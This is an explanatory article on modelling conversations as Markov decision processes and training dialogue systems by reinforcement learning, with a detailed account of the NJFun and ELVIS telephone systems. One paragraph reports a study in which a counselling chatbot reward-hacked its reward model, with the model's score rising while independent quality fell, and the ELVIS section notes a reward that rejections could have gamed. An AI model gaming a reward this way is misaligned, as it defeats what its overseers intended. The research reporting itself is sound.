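# Reinforcement learning for long conversations with people: dialogue as a Markov decision process and the problems of optimising cumulative reward

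## How a conversation is modelled as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Researchers first used it mainly for games and control problems. In dialogue, the program is a system that talks with a person, such as an automated telephone line or a chatbot, and its actions are its replies. Reinforcement learning is attractive for dialogue because it can handle delayed rewards. A reply changes what the person says next, and it may take several more exchanges to tell whether the reply was good.

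Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation and the reward depend only on the current situation and action. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, showed how to model dialogue this way. They tested the approach on an air travel information service. They estimated user behaviour from data, built a simulated user from those estimates, and let a learning algorithm practise on it. The algorithm learned a fairly complex strategy, close to one that several research groups had designed by hand. Researchers used the same terms to describe the first systems that learned from real callers, including NJFun, a telephone guide to New Jersey, and still use them for chatbots built on large language models.

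### The parts of the model

A person writes to a travel-booking assistant, "I need to be in Portland on Friday," which could mean Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine.

The *state* is the information about the interaction so far on which the assistant bases its next choice. Here it might include the date, Friday, the destination, "Portland", and the fact that the city is still ambiguous. An *action* is something the assistant can do in that state. Here it can list flights to Oregon, list flights to Maine, or ask which city the traveller means. A *transition* is the move to the next state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. If the assistant asks which Portland, the traveller may reply "Maine", change the date, or close the window, and each outcome has its own probability.

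The *environment* is everything outside the system's control. For a booking assistant, that means a database of flights and, above all, the user. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on NJFun, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000) treated the whole population of callers as the environment, so their transition probabilities described what a typical caller would do next. A chess program can practise against itself, but a dialogue system cannot produce a conversation alone, as Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. Developers therefore need either real people, who are rarely available during training, or a user simulator, a program that plays the user and is hard to make realistic.

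The *reward* is a number the system receives after each action, and the designer chooses the rule that sets it. It could be the traveller's rating of each reply, or 1 for a correct booking and 0 for anything else, perhaps with a small deduction for every turn (one user message and the system's reply). The same conversation can score well under one reward and badly under another. For example, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) lists the number of turns per session as something a task assistant should minimise and a social chatbot should maximise. The mathematics allows any reward, including one that doesn't match what the traveller needs. Researchers call this mismatch reward misspecification.

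A *policy* is the rule by which the system picks an action in each state. It is usually a probability distribution, written π(a | s), so a policy might ask "Which Portland?" seven times in ten and guess Oregon the other three. The *horizon* is how far ahead the rewards counted in training reach: one reply, one booking, or every trip the customer takes in a year. Within that horizon the *discount factor*, a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. Adding everything up from step t onwards gives the *return*, or cumulative reward:

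Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It obeys a recursion that most learning methods exploit:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, V(s′) is the expected return from the next state on, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In the travel example, the Q-value of asking is the immediate reward for the question plus the discounted value of the states the traveller's answer may lead to. If the Q-values of the best possible policy were known, the assistant could choose the action with the highest Q-value, without further planning.

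### Whether to ask or to answer

Suppose the assistant must either guess the traveller's city or ask for it. If it guesses and lists flights at once, the traveller rates the reply 0.6 because it looks helpful, but the booking has only a 50% chance of success. If it asks, the reply looks less helpful and is rated 0.2, but the chance of success rises to 90%. A successful booking gives a reward of 2, one step later.

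The return from answering is 0.6 + γ × 0.5 × 2, or 0.6 + γ. The return from asking is 0.2 + γ × 0.9 × 2, or 0.2 + 1.8γ. Asking yields 0.4 less now but 0.8γ more later, so its return is higher only when γ exceeds 0.5.

| Discount factor γ | Return from answering at once | Return from asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
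| 1 | 1.60 | 2.00 |

The top row shows myopic training, which scores each reply only by its immediate reward. A myopic assistant keeps guessing however much it is trained, because guessing earns the highest immediate reward.

The longer success is delayed, the higher γ must be for asking to be the better choice. If success comes five steps later, both future terms are multiplied by γ⁵, so γ⁵ must be above 0.5, which means γ must be above about 0.87. A discount factor high enough for asking to be better in a two-step exchange can therefore be too low in a long one.

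One reason to discount future rewards is that an undiscounted sum over an endless interaction may be infinite. Another, which Paek and Chickering (2005) note in *The Markov Assumption in Spoken Dialogue Management*, is that discounting favours finishing the dialogue as soon as possible. They add that real dialogues are finite anyway because frustrated users end them. For short task dialogues, the choice of discount factor may hardly matter. Singh and colleagues found that NJFun learned the same policy under any reasonable discount factor, and they set it to 1.

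### What the state has to contain

The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Whether this is true depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose a booking assistant's state contains only the destination, the date and the latest message, and the traveller has already turned down two morning flights. The assumption fails because those two refusals affect how the traveller will respond to a third morning flight, but the state doesn't include them.

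Paek and Chickering raised this objection against the dialogue systems of their day. People in conversation share knowledge of what they have said and understood, and this common ground only grows. The standard defence is that designers can add the relevant history to the state as extra variables. Paek and Chickering replied that designers usually do not know in advance which variables are relevant, so the defence replaces one assumption with another. They tested the point with a simulated user of a voice-controlled web browser. The system could carry out the command it had probably heard, ask for confirmation, ask for a repetition, or ignore the sound as noise, and no dialogue ran past three utterances. It earned 100 points for executing the correct command, lost 100 for executing a wrong one, and lost 75 for each confirmation or repetition it requested. Models built on the Markov assumption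 did worse than an alternative that predicted the total reward from features accumulating over the dialogue. The test was small and used a synthetic voice, but it shows that the assumption can reduce performance even in very short dialogues.

Using the whole transcript as the state satisfies the Markov assumption by construction. The transcript contains everything either side has said, and the next one is the old one with the assistant's reply and the user's answer added. Singh and colleagues called this choice "obvious but impractical". It is impractical because transcripts of any considerable length practically never repeat. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different transcripts of 100 tokens. NJFun's designers estimated transition probabilities by counting how often an action in a given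 state had led to each next state. With transcripts as states, every count would be zero or one.

Early systems therefore compressed the conversation into a small number of states. If a travel assistant tracks three facts (city, date and budget) and marks each as unknown, doubtful, probable or confirmed, it has 4³ = 64 states. A modest number of calls can fill in a table of that size, but the system cannot take account of anything the states leave out. Present-day systems mostly keep the full transcript and rely on a neural network to treat similar transcripts alike. The problem of a vast state space then becomes one of generalisation, because the system depends on lessons from the training conversations carrying over to new ones.

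A second, often unnoticed assumption is that the transition probabilities stay fixed over time. Paek and Chickering considered this reasonable for a service with a large and changing public, where individual differences average out, but doubtful for a system with a few regular users, whose preferences may shift as they get used to it. The assumption is even more doubtful when the horizon is months long and the system's own replies help shift those preferences.

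### The hidden goal

Even a complete transcript does not include the city the traveller has in mind, which is what the booking assistant most needs to know. The traveller's goal is part of the state, but the assistant can only infer it from what the traveller says. A process whose state is partly hidden is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It keeps the states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor of an MDP and adds a set of observations, a probability for each observation given the true state, and a starting guess about that state.

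The POMDP became the leading framework for spoken dialogue partly because speech recognisers made so many mistakes. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the error rate at 15% to 30% of words in places such as cars and public spaces. A system that committed itself to its best guess at every turn would often build on a mishearing. Their remedy was to have the system carry a *belief state*, a probability distribution over all the states the world might be in, and to choose actions on the basis of that whole distribution. After action a and a new observation o′, the belief in each state s′ becomes

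b′(s′) = η · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all previous states s carries the old belief forward, allowing for a change in the goal. The middle factor measures how well s′ explains what the system has just heard, and η rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the travel assistant works by telephone and starts with a belief of 0.5 for each Portland. It asks which one the caller means, and the recogniser returns "Maine". If the recogniser returns "Maine" 90% of the time when the caller said Maine and 10% of the time when the caller said Oregon, the unscaled beliefs are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Maine and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Oregon. These rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The question is useful because it changes the belief, which is why it raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% in the ask-or-answer example. If the caller repeats the answer and the recogniser returns "Maine"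 again, the belief in Maine rises to almost 0.99.

Exact calculation is infeasible for systems much larger than this. Young and colleagues noted that even a moderately sized system can have more than 10¹⁰ states, and as many actions and observations. They described systems that split the state into the user's goal, the user's latest utterance and the dialogue history. These systems then tracked only the most likely hypotheses or treated parts of the goal separately.

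A chatbot built on a language model normally has no explicit belief state, only the transcript. In principle the transcript is enough, because if the initial belief is fixed and updated after each message, the resulting belief depends only on the transcript. Treating the transcript as the state therefore turns the POMDP back into an MDP. The uncertainty about Oregon and Maine remains in the model as uncertainty about what the traveller will say next. Whether a given network uses the clues in a transcript well is an empirical question.

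### One action per token or one per turn

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and this leaves two ways of deciding what counts as an action.

In the token-level version, each token is an action. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the sequence of tokens so far. Choosing a token appends it to the sequence deterministically, until the model produces the special token that ends its reply. The other party's entire message is then appended in a single, unpredictable step. The reward comes at the end of the conversation and measures how well the system reached its goal.

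In the turn-level version, the whole reply is one action. The state is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and in every transition the assistant replies and the user responds. Jiang and colleagues use this version for interactions of several turns, as does *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

A booking that takes 8 replies of 150 tokens each involves 8 decisions if each reply is an action, or 1,200 if each token is. The turn-level description has a shorter horizon, but the number of possible actions at each step is astronomical because every possible reply is a separate action. The token-level description limits each choice to the model's vocabulary and matches how the model generates text, but the learning algorithm then has to assign credit for a final reward across more than a thousand steps.

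The effect of a discount factor depends on whether it applies to each turn or each token. At 0.99 per turn, a reward eight turns away keeps 92% of its value, while at 0.99 per token, a reward 1,200 tokens away keeps less than a hundred-thousandth. In the earlier choice between asking and answering, if success arrives at the end of the next 150-token reply, a discount factor of 0.99 per token shrinks the future terms to 22% of their value. Answering is then worth 0.82 and asking 0.60, so the assistant guesses. Asking would be worth more only with a discount factor above roughly 0.995 per token.

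Li and colleagues raise a further objection to the token version, which concerns the critic, a second network that many training methods use to predict the return from the current state. Each step within a reply adds one token to the state, but the step between replies adds a whole block of outside text. A critic that covers both kinds of step tends towards an average that fits neither. In their experiments the turn-level critic gave better results. The tasks were a simulated web shop and a box-pushing puzzle, so the argument about mismatched steps is more likely to apply to conversation than the size of the gain is.

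### The policy gradient

Most training of language models by reinforcement learning uses some form of policy gradient, a family of methods that raise the probability of actions followed by above-average return. With θ for the adjustable numbers inside the model and J(θ) for the expected return of the policy they produce, the formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

The left side is the direction of change in θ that raises the expected return fastest. On the right, E is an average over the conversations the current policy would have, estimated in practice from a batch of conversations it did have. The sum runs over the steps t of a conversation. The factor γᵗ⁻¹ gives later steps less weight, and equals 1 when γ is 1. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the direction that would make the chosen action more probable in that state, and the last bracket determines how far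 to move along it and whether to move forwards or backwards. Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, so it excludes rewards from before the action. b(sₜ) is a *baseline*, an estimate of the return expected from that state before the action is chosen. The action becomes more likely if the return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient estimate. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely, and the effects of subtracting the same amount for every action cancel out on average. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) states that the baseline must not depend on the current action.

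The baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose the travel assistant has a single parameter that tilts it towards asking, it starts with even odds of asking or guessing, and γ is 1. The true gradient is then 0.1 in favour of asking. Estimates from individual conversations scatter widely around that figure, because a lucky guess returns 2.6 and an unlucky one 0.6, while a question usually returns 2.2 but occasionally 0.2. The variance of a one-conversation estimate is 0.98 without a baseline and 0.17 with a baseline of 1.8, the average return. Even in this problem, which has only one decision, the assistant would need about 98 conversations without the baseline, or 17 with it, before the typical error of the averaged estimate shrank to the size of the gradient itself.

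Credit assignment, the work of finding out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later reward, is harder in longer conversations. If a twelve-turn conversation ends in a correct booking, the simplest form of the policy gradient makes all twelve replies more likely, including the one that annoyed the traveller. These undeserved increases cancel only over many conversations. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the resulting noise. When a conversation of H steps has a single final reward between 0 and 1, the gradient estimate is that reward multiplied by the sum of H direction terms. Each term averages zero and has an expected squared size of at most C, and terms from different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of the estimate is at most C × H. If rewards instead accumulate at every step, the return can grow with H, so its square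 contributes a factor of H² and the standard bound grows with H³.

Even in the milder case, when conversations double in length, a developer may need twice as many of them to hold the noise steady, which means four times as many exchanges in total. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also concludes that noise grows roughly linearly with length for language-model agents. It adds that the relevant length is the conversation's actual length, so a booking that needs three exchanges but takes twelve has the noise of a twelve-exchange conversation.

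*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) shows that when each action's score counts only later rewards and the discount factor γ is below 1, the bound on the variance stays finite however long the interaction runs. But the bound contains 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,000 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000,000 when γ is 0.99. A discount factor high enough to make asking a question worthwhile therefore also allows much more variance.

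A better baseline helps more directly, and two popular methods provide one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts from the same starting point and compares each with the group's average, which avoids training a critic but gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Wei and colleagues compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In a simulated pendulum task five steps long, GRPO outperformed PPO even at the smallest batch size, four attempts. At 25 steps it needed batches of between 256 and about 1,000 attempts to outperform PPO, and at 200 steps it needed about 65,000 to match or outperform it. With language models working at a computer's command line for up to 64 turns, GRPO matched PPO only at the largest batch size tested, about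 2,000 attempts. None of these runs involved a human partner, and GRPO is harder to use with people because a traveller will not repeat the same opening sixteen times, as a simulator can.

A policy gradient method also learns only from replies that the policy tries. If the assistant stops asking questions early in training, it cannot learn from later conversations that questions increase cumulative reward. Researchers therefore monitor policy entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions.

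### Scoring single replies and scoring whole conversations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use of reinforcement learning on chatbots, mostly leaves out the long horizon. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a neural network called the reward model learns to give the preferred reply the higher score. A policy gradient then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. The prompt may contain a long conversation, but the training covers only the next reply. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method as a decision process with a horizon of 1, meaning that whatever the user does after the reply has no effect on its score.

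Raters cannot make up for this just by being thoughtful. Suppose a rater compares a list of flights to Oregon with the question "Which Portland?" The list looks better because users usually want direct answers. The question may be the better reply, but that depends on how the traveller responds and what the assistant then does with the answer, and the rater sees neither. If raters could score each reply by its true Q-value, an assistant trained on single replies would ask whenever asking was right, so the problem lies in the rating of 0.2.

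Some evidence suggests that training on single replies can also make later replies worse. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained this way on reasoning problems solve them well but revise badly. When told to try again, they tend to repeat their last answer. One common training method lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 78.0% to 65.7% on the paper's measure of effective answers over several turns. However, "try again" gives a model almost no information, while a traveller who objects to a flight will usually give a reason.

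The alternative is to score whole conversations. Shani and colleagues had their judge compare two complete dialogues, and they derived a form of Q-value that uses this comparison to value individual turns. In their test, one language model taught a topic to another that played a student, and the judge compared the dialogues using written principles of good teaching. Training on whole dialogues worked clearly better than training on single turns. CollabLLM, an assistant based on a related idea, is rewarded for how the conversation ends.

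Jiang and colleagues use single-reply training methods to optimise whole conversations. They deploy a policy, log complete conversations with their outcomes, and compute the return that followed each reply. They then train a reward model to predict that return from the transcript and the reply, so its output estimates the turn-level Q-value. Ordinary single-reply training against this model improves the policy for the whole conversation, because a classical theorem shows that a policy that picks actions with a higher expected Q-value in every state also earns a higher return overall. Training does not require running a simulator. The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated Q-values are, and they are unreliable for kinds of reply that the deployed policy seldom gave. The experiments used six negotiation games between language models.

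Optimising over a longer horizon does not fix a flawed reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. When they trained it on single replies, the reward model's score kept rising, while the score on an independent test of counselling quality rose and then fell. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. One symptom was that about 60% of replies came to begin with "Okay". The researchers then let the chatbot hold up to four turns with a simulated patient and rewarded it with the average score over its replies. The independent test score again rose and then fell, and several of the same tricks reappeared, even though there was some reason to expect an improvement because the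 reward model's input now included the chatbot's repetition across turns.

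## NJFun, a telephone guide trained on 311 calls

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's air-travel system trained only with a simulated traveller, and the two exchanged meanings rather than speech. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, describes how the system learned to wait until it knew many of the traveller's constraints before querying the flight database. It had so much freedom during training that, as Singh and colleagues point out, it could open a conversation by saying goodbye. Real callers would not put up with this, so researchers who wanted to learn from them had to keep every conversation sensible, and they had only a few hundred conversations to learn from.

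Walker's own system, ELVIS, read people their email over the telephone. It could lead the caller through narrow questions or wait for the caller to say what to do, and it had three ways of summarising a mailbox and three of reading out messages. During training, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in all, while ELVIS chose among these options at random.

Walker thought that no simple measure would do as the reward. A caller may finish the task and still dislike the call, for example because the system confirmed every word. So Walker fitted a formula to the data. After each call the caller filled in a survey, which gave a satisfaction score between 8 and 40, and a regression estimated that score from things the researchers could measure in the call:

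Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Completion is whether callers thought they had done the task. Recognition measures how much of the caller's meaning ELVIS understood. The last two terms are how often callers interrupted ELVIS and how often it rejected what they said by replying that it had not understood. All four terms are on a common scale, so their weights can be compared. The formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction. Oddly, with the other terms held fixed, the reward increases when ELVIS rejects more of what the caller says. This did no harm because ELVIS could not choose when to reject, but a system that could might have gained reward by rejecting more.

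The learned policy led the caller with narrow questions and read out the first matching message straight away. Six new people tested it in 18 calls. Average satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7, with a p-value of 0.047. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the policies were equally good, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Average call length also rose, from 312 seconds to 369. Training calls in which ELVIS happened to lead already averaged 28.9 for satisfaction, so some of the gain came from dropping the other style. Walker adds that task completion would have been useless as a reward here, because callers could finish the tasks with any of the strategies and the algorithm would have found no difference between them.

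Walker then joined Singh, Litman and Kearns to build NJFun, and for NJFun they did make completion the reward.

### What NJFun could decide

NJFun told callers about things to do in New Jersey, such as museums, wineries and zoos. It searched its database by activity, location and time of day, and asked the caller for each at most twice. If it still had no answer, it moved on and searched with a wildcard, which matches anything.

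Singh and colleagues let the system learn two kinds of decision. The first was who should take the initiative. NJFun could open with "How may I help you?" and listen for any of the three facts, or it could ask for an activity and listen only for activities. The open question lets a caller give all three facts at once, but the speech recogniser makes more mistakes because it has to distinguish between many more possible phrases. When NJFun had to repeat a question, it could also ask for one fact while listening for the others. The second decision was whether to confirm what it had heard ("Did you say you want to go in the morning?") or carry on. Confirming catches errors but adds an exchange. Designers disagreed about both decisions, and some callers like even unnecessary confirmations because they show that the system is following.

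The researchers fixed everything else by hand. They also worded the prompts so that any sequence of random choices would still sound coherent.

The running system kept 14 variables, including the actual town and activity. For learning, the researchers boiled these down to seven:

| Feature | What it records |
|---|---|
| Greeting | Whether NJFun has greeted the caller |
| Attribute | Whether it is working on the activity, the location or the time, or has finished |
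| Confidence | Low, medium or high confidence from the recogniser, or the caller's "yes" or "no" to a confirmation |
| Value | Whether it has a value for the current attribute |
| Tries | How often it has asked for that attribute |
| Grammar | Whether the recogniser was listening for anything or only for the attribute in question |
| History | Whether an earlier attribute gave trouble |

Only 62 of the 960 combinations of these features can occur in a call. The state omits the town itself because the system should decide whether to confirm "Lambertville" in the same way as "Stanhope". Other omissions could matter more, such as how well the recogniser has done over the whole call.

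The team had already seen that a feature missing from the state could trap a policy in a loop. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Singh, Kearns and colleagues applied the same method to 146 recorded calls to a train timetable service. In one experiment, the state recorded which facts the service had obtained but not which ones the caller had confirmed. Confirming the departure city therefore left the state unchanged, so a policy that chose to confirm it once would have kept doing so forever. The learned policy happened to avoid this loop.

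In 42 of NJFun's 62 states the system had a choice between two actions. That makes 2⁴² possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

### Learning from random choices

The training calls came from 54 AT&T employees who had no connection to the project and used their office phones. Each had six tasks, such as finding a museum near Morristown for a rainy afternoon. Whenever NJFun had a choice of two actions, it picked one at random with equal probability. The training produced 311 complete calls.

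The 311 calls are far too few to try out trillions of policies, but the method only has to compare two actions in each of 42 states. That means estimating 84 values, and each call gives evidence about several of them. In the opening state, the system used the open greeting 156 times and the narrow one 155 times. Only eight states, all near the end of a call, had fewer than ten visits each.

At the end of each call, NJFun received a reward of 1 if it had searched the database with exactly the activity, location and time in the caller's task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers could calculate this reward from the logs because they had set the tasks, but a public service would not know what its callers had wanted.

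The researchers estimated the transition probabilities from counts in the logs and then computed Q-values by value iteration. Value iteration starts with rough values, recalculates each one from the values of the states that follow it, assuming the best action there, and repeats until the values barely change.

A made-up example shows one such step for the opening state. Suppose that after the open greeting NJFun recognises an activity with high confidence 50% of the time, recognises one with low confidence 30% of the time, and gets nothing usable the other 20%. The current value estimates for these situations are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, so the open greeting is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.17. After the narrow greeting, NJFun recognises the activity with high confidence 70% of the time, but that situation is worth only 0.2 because the caller has not yet mentioned a town or a time.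 Suppose it recognises the activity with low confidence 20% of the time, which is worth 0, and gets nothing usable the other 10%, which is again worth −0.3. The narrow greeting is then worth 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.11. The policy should therefore open with "How may I help you?", even though the recogniser makes more mistakes after that greeting.

The real calculation gave the same result. The learned policy began with the open greeting and became more directive when it had to repeat a question. When it asked again about the activity, it listened only for activities, but when it asked again about the location, it usually still listened for the time as well. It mostly confirmed answers that it had recognised with low confidence, though the confidence level at which it stopped confirming differed between attributes. Singh and colleagues write that they would not have predicted the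 way the policy fell back to more directive questions. ELVIS had learned to lead from the start, but it had to keep one style for the whole call, whereas NJFun could begin with an open question and become more directive when something went wrong.

The reward did not favour short calls. The researchers used no discounting, so a correct search earned as much after eleven exchanges as after three.

### Two calls

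In this example of the states from a logged call, the caller's task was to find a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The digits in the left column give the values of the seven state features, in the order of the table above.

| State | Situation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | NJFun has not yet greeted the caller | Open greeting | 0 |
| 1 1 2 1 0 0 0 | It has an activity, with high confidence | Carry on without confirming | 0 |
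| 1 2 2 1 0 0 1 | It already has a location, with high confidence and no earlier trouble | Confirm the location | 0 |
| 1 3 2 1 0 0 1 | It already has a time, with high confidence and no earlier trouble | Confirm the time | 0 |
| 1 4 0 0 0 0 0 | It has finished collecting facts | Search and report | 1 |

The caller answered the greeting by asking for winetasting in Lambertville in the morning. The recogniser's output was garbled but included the activity, town and time. NJFun didn't confirm the activity, so the state changed without the system saying anything. It then asked the caller to confirm the town and the time, got a "yes" to each, and found a winery. The caller rated the call "good".

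A call about historic sites in Stanhope went worse. NJFun happened to choose the narrow greeting, which asked for an activity. The caller gave the activity, town and time together, but NJFun kept only the activity, which it misidentified as a zoo. Confirmation caught that mistake. NJFun then said "Please give me more information", and the caller, who had already given it, said nothing. NJFun asked again for the town, but the caller's answer, "Visit a historic", did not contain one. By the time the caller said "Stanhope", NJFun was expecting a time of day. It offered 11 historic sites from all over New Jersey, and the caller rated the call "bad".

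This call also shows how strict the reward was. NJFun had the right activity and time, and its list may well have included Stanhope's historic sites, but the call still counted as a failure, just like one that sent a caller to the wrong town. Because NJFun received the −1 only at the end of the call, finding out whether the narrow greeting or the vague follow-up caused the failure required comparing many other calls.

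### Completion rose but satisfaction did not

The researchers then installed the learned policy, and 21 other AT&T employees tried the same six tasks, which gave 124 complete calls. The completion rate was 64%, against 52% in training. The p-value was 0.059, just short of the usual threshold. Singh and colleagues also compared the two sets of calls on measures that the training had not used:

| Measure (range) | Training calls | Test calls | p-value |
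|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion, the reward (−1 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy of the database search (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's rating of the call (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "It was easy to find the place" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "I knew what I could say" (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
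| "NJFun understood what I said" (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The two measures closest to the reward also improved, and more clearly than the reward itself, which makes it less likely that the gain in completion was luck. None of the callers' five answers changed significantly, and three got slightly worse, including willingness to use the system again.

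The test had only 21 people, too few to rule out a modest rise or fall in satisfaction, so the survey is not evidence that training for completion made callers less happy. It does show that completion can rise by 12 percentage points without callers reporting an improvement. The tasks may be part of the reason, since someone told to look for an evening cruise loses little if the search fails and may mind the extra questions more. The reward did not penalise those questions.

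Extreme answers, both very good and very bad, also became rarer on all five survey questions. Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation. One possibility is that a fixed policy produces more uniform calls than a system that chooses at random, so fewer callers have an unusually smooth or frustrating time.

The choice of measure does not always matter so much. When the researchers calculated the best policy for completion with partial credit, it was almost the same as the one they had installed. In the earlier work on train timetables, Singh and colleagues replaced one reward, whether callers would use the service again, with another, whether callers believed they had completed the task, and most of the results did not change. But both of those rewards came from callers' opinions, whereas NJFun's came from the log, which can show that a search was correct but not whether the caller found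 the call tiresome.

### Practised callers gained and new ones did not

Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four tasks, a highly significant gain, but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, a drop that could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues suspected that practice explained the difference. They treated callers as novices on the first two tasks and as practised users on the last four, because earlier research had found that newcomers to such systems perform about as well as experts after two tasks.

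That reading would explain the result. "How may I help you?" is a good opening only for callers who know that NJFun needs an activity, a place and a time. About two thirds of the training calls came from people who had already made at least two. The state had no feature for experience, so the method averaged over new and experienced callers and learned a policy that suited the experienced majority.

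However, the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of the tasks, because everyone did the six tasks in the same order. With the random training policy, callers did much worse on the last four tasks than on the first two (46% against 66%). Practice is unlikely to have caused that drop, so the later tasks were probably harder. The learned policy may have helped with hard tasks, regardless of who was calling.

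If practice is the right explanation, it matters because a visitor to New Jersey might call a telephone guide only once. Singh and colleagues accept that a system used mainly by novices might need retraining. Adding a feature that records the caller's experience would also help, because the system could then greet new and returning callers differently, but it would roughly double the number of values to estimate from the same 311 calls.

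### The model's forecast was too high

The training system made its choices at random, so beating it is a modest achievement. A good hand-designed policy would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers could not agree on which was best, and testing several would have been expensive. Instead, they used the training calls to estimate how well such policies would have done. Because NJFun had chosen at random, some calls happened to match exactly what a given fixed policy would have done, and the average reward of those calls is an unbiased estimate of that policy's expected reward.

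The learned policy was compared with five standard policies, including one that always led the caller and never confirmed. Each standard policy matched between 5 and 15 calls. The learned policy matched 12 and averaged 0.67 on them, well above four of the standard policies. The best standard policy, which always left the initiative to the caller and always confirmed, averaged 0.27 on 11 calls, and the difference between it and the learned policy was not statistically significant.

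This comparison favours the learned policy because the researchers used the same calls to help choose it. When an algorithm picks the best of trillions of policies on noisy data, it tends to pick one whose good results are partly luck. The figures are consistent with this. The model built from the training calls predicted an average reward of 0.534 for the learned policy, equivalent to completing about 77% of calls, but the average with new callers was 0.274, or 64%. Differences between the two groups of callers could also explain the shortfall, but its size is a reason to test a learned policy on new people rather than trust the model's prediction.

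To check the model more broadly, Singh and colleagues generated 1,000 random policies and compared the model's forecast for each with the average reward of the matching calls. The correlation was 0.31, rising to 0.5 among policies with more than ten matching calls, and the forecasts were about right on average. So the seven features helped predict how calls would go. The test is weaker evidence about the optimised policy than about random ones, because an algorithm that looks for the highest forecast will tend to choose a policy whose reward the model overestimates.

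### Doubts about the Markov assumption

NJFun's designers knew that their state left out some information about the dialogue. In the earlier paper, Singh and colleagues accepted that theory supports using a short list of features only to the extent that the list makes the dialogue Markovian, but they hoped that small violations would do little damage. They also warned against choosing between two lists by comparing the best values predicted with each, because the list with the higher prediction may not be the better one.

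In the 2005 web-browser test by Paek and Chickering of Microsoft Research, the Markov models ended up performing worse than a model that predicted the total reward of a dialogue directly. The direct model performed worse for about the first 500 of 1,000 simulated trials and better after that. It had only 9 variables, while the full Markov model had 90.

The details make the result weaker evidence about the Markov assumption. The winning model could use information from earlier utterances, but the learning procedure selected only features of the current one, so a longer memory can't explain why it won. Letting the Markov model look back one step further changed none of its actions. The main difference was that the winner skipped modelling how one state leads to the next, and so avoided the errors that step introduces. Lack of memory did hurt one model. It ignored everything before the current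 utterance, including the system's own last action, so it could not distinguish a request to repeat from a request to confirm. It did worse than a system that simply carried out the command it had most probably heard.

Paek and Chickering were cautious about generalising this result. The browser had few commands and actions, and another model might have performed best with a different set of features. For designers of systems like NJFun, their results suggest that the choice of features matters at least as much as the formal assumption.

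### Keeping several guesses alive

NJFun could not observe what the caller wanted, so it used its best guess and attached a rough confidence level. It had to ask the caller to find out whether the guess was wrong. Singh and colleagues suggested that a POMDP, which treats part of the state as hidden, would often suit such situations better.

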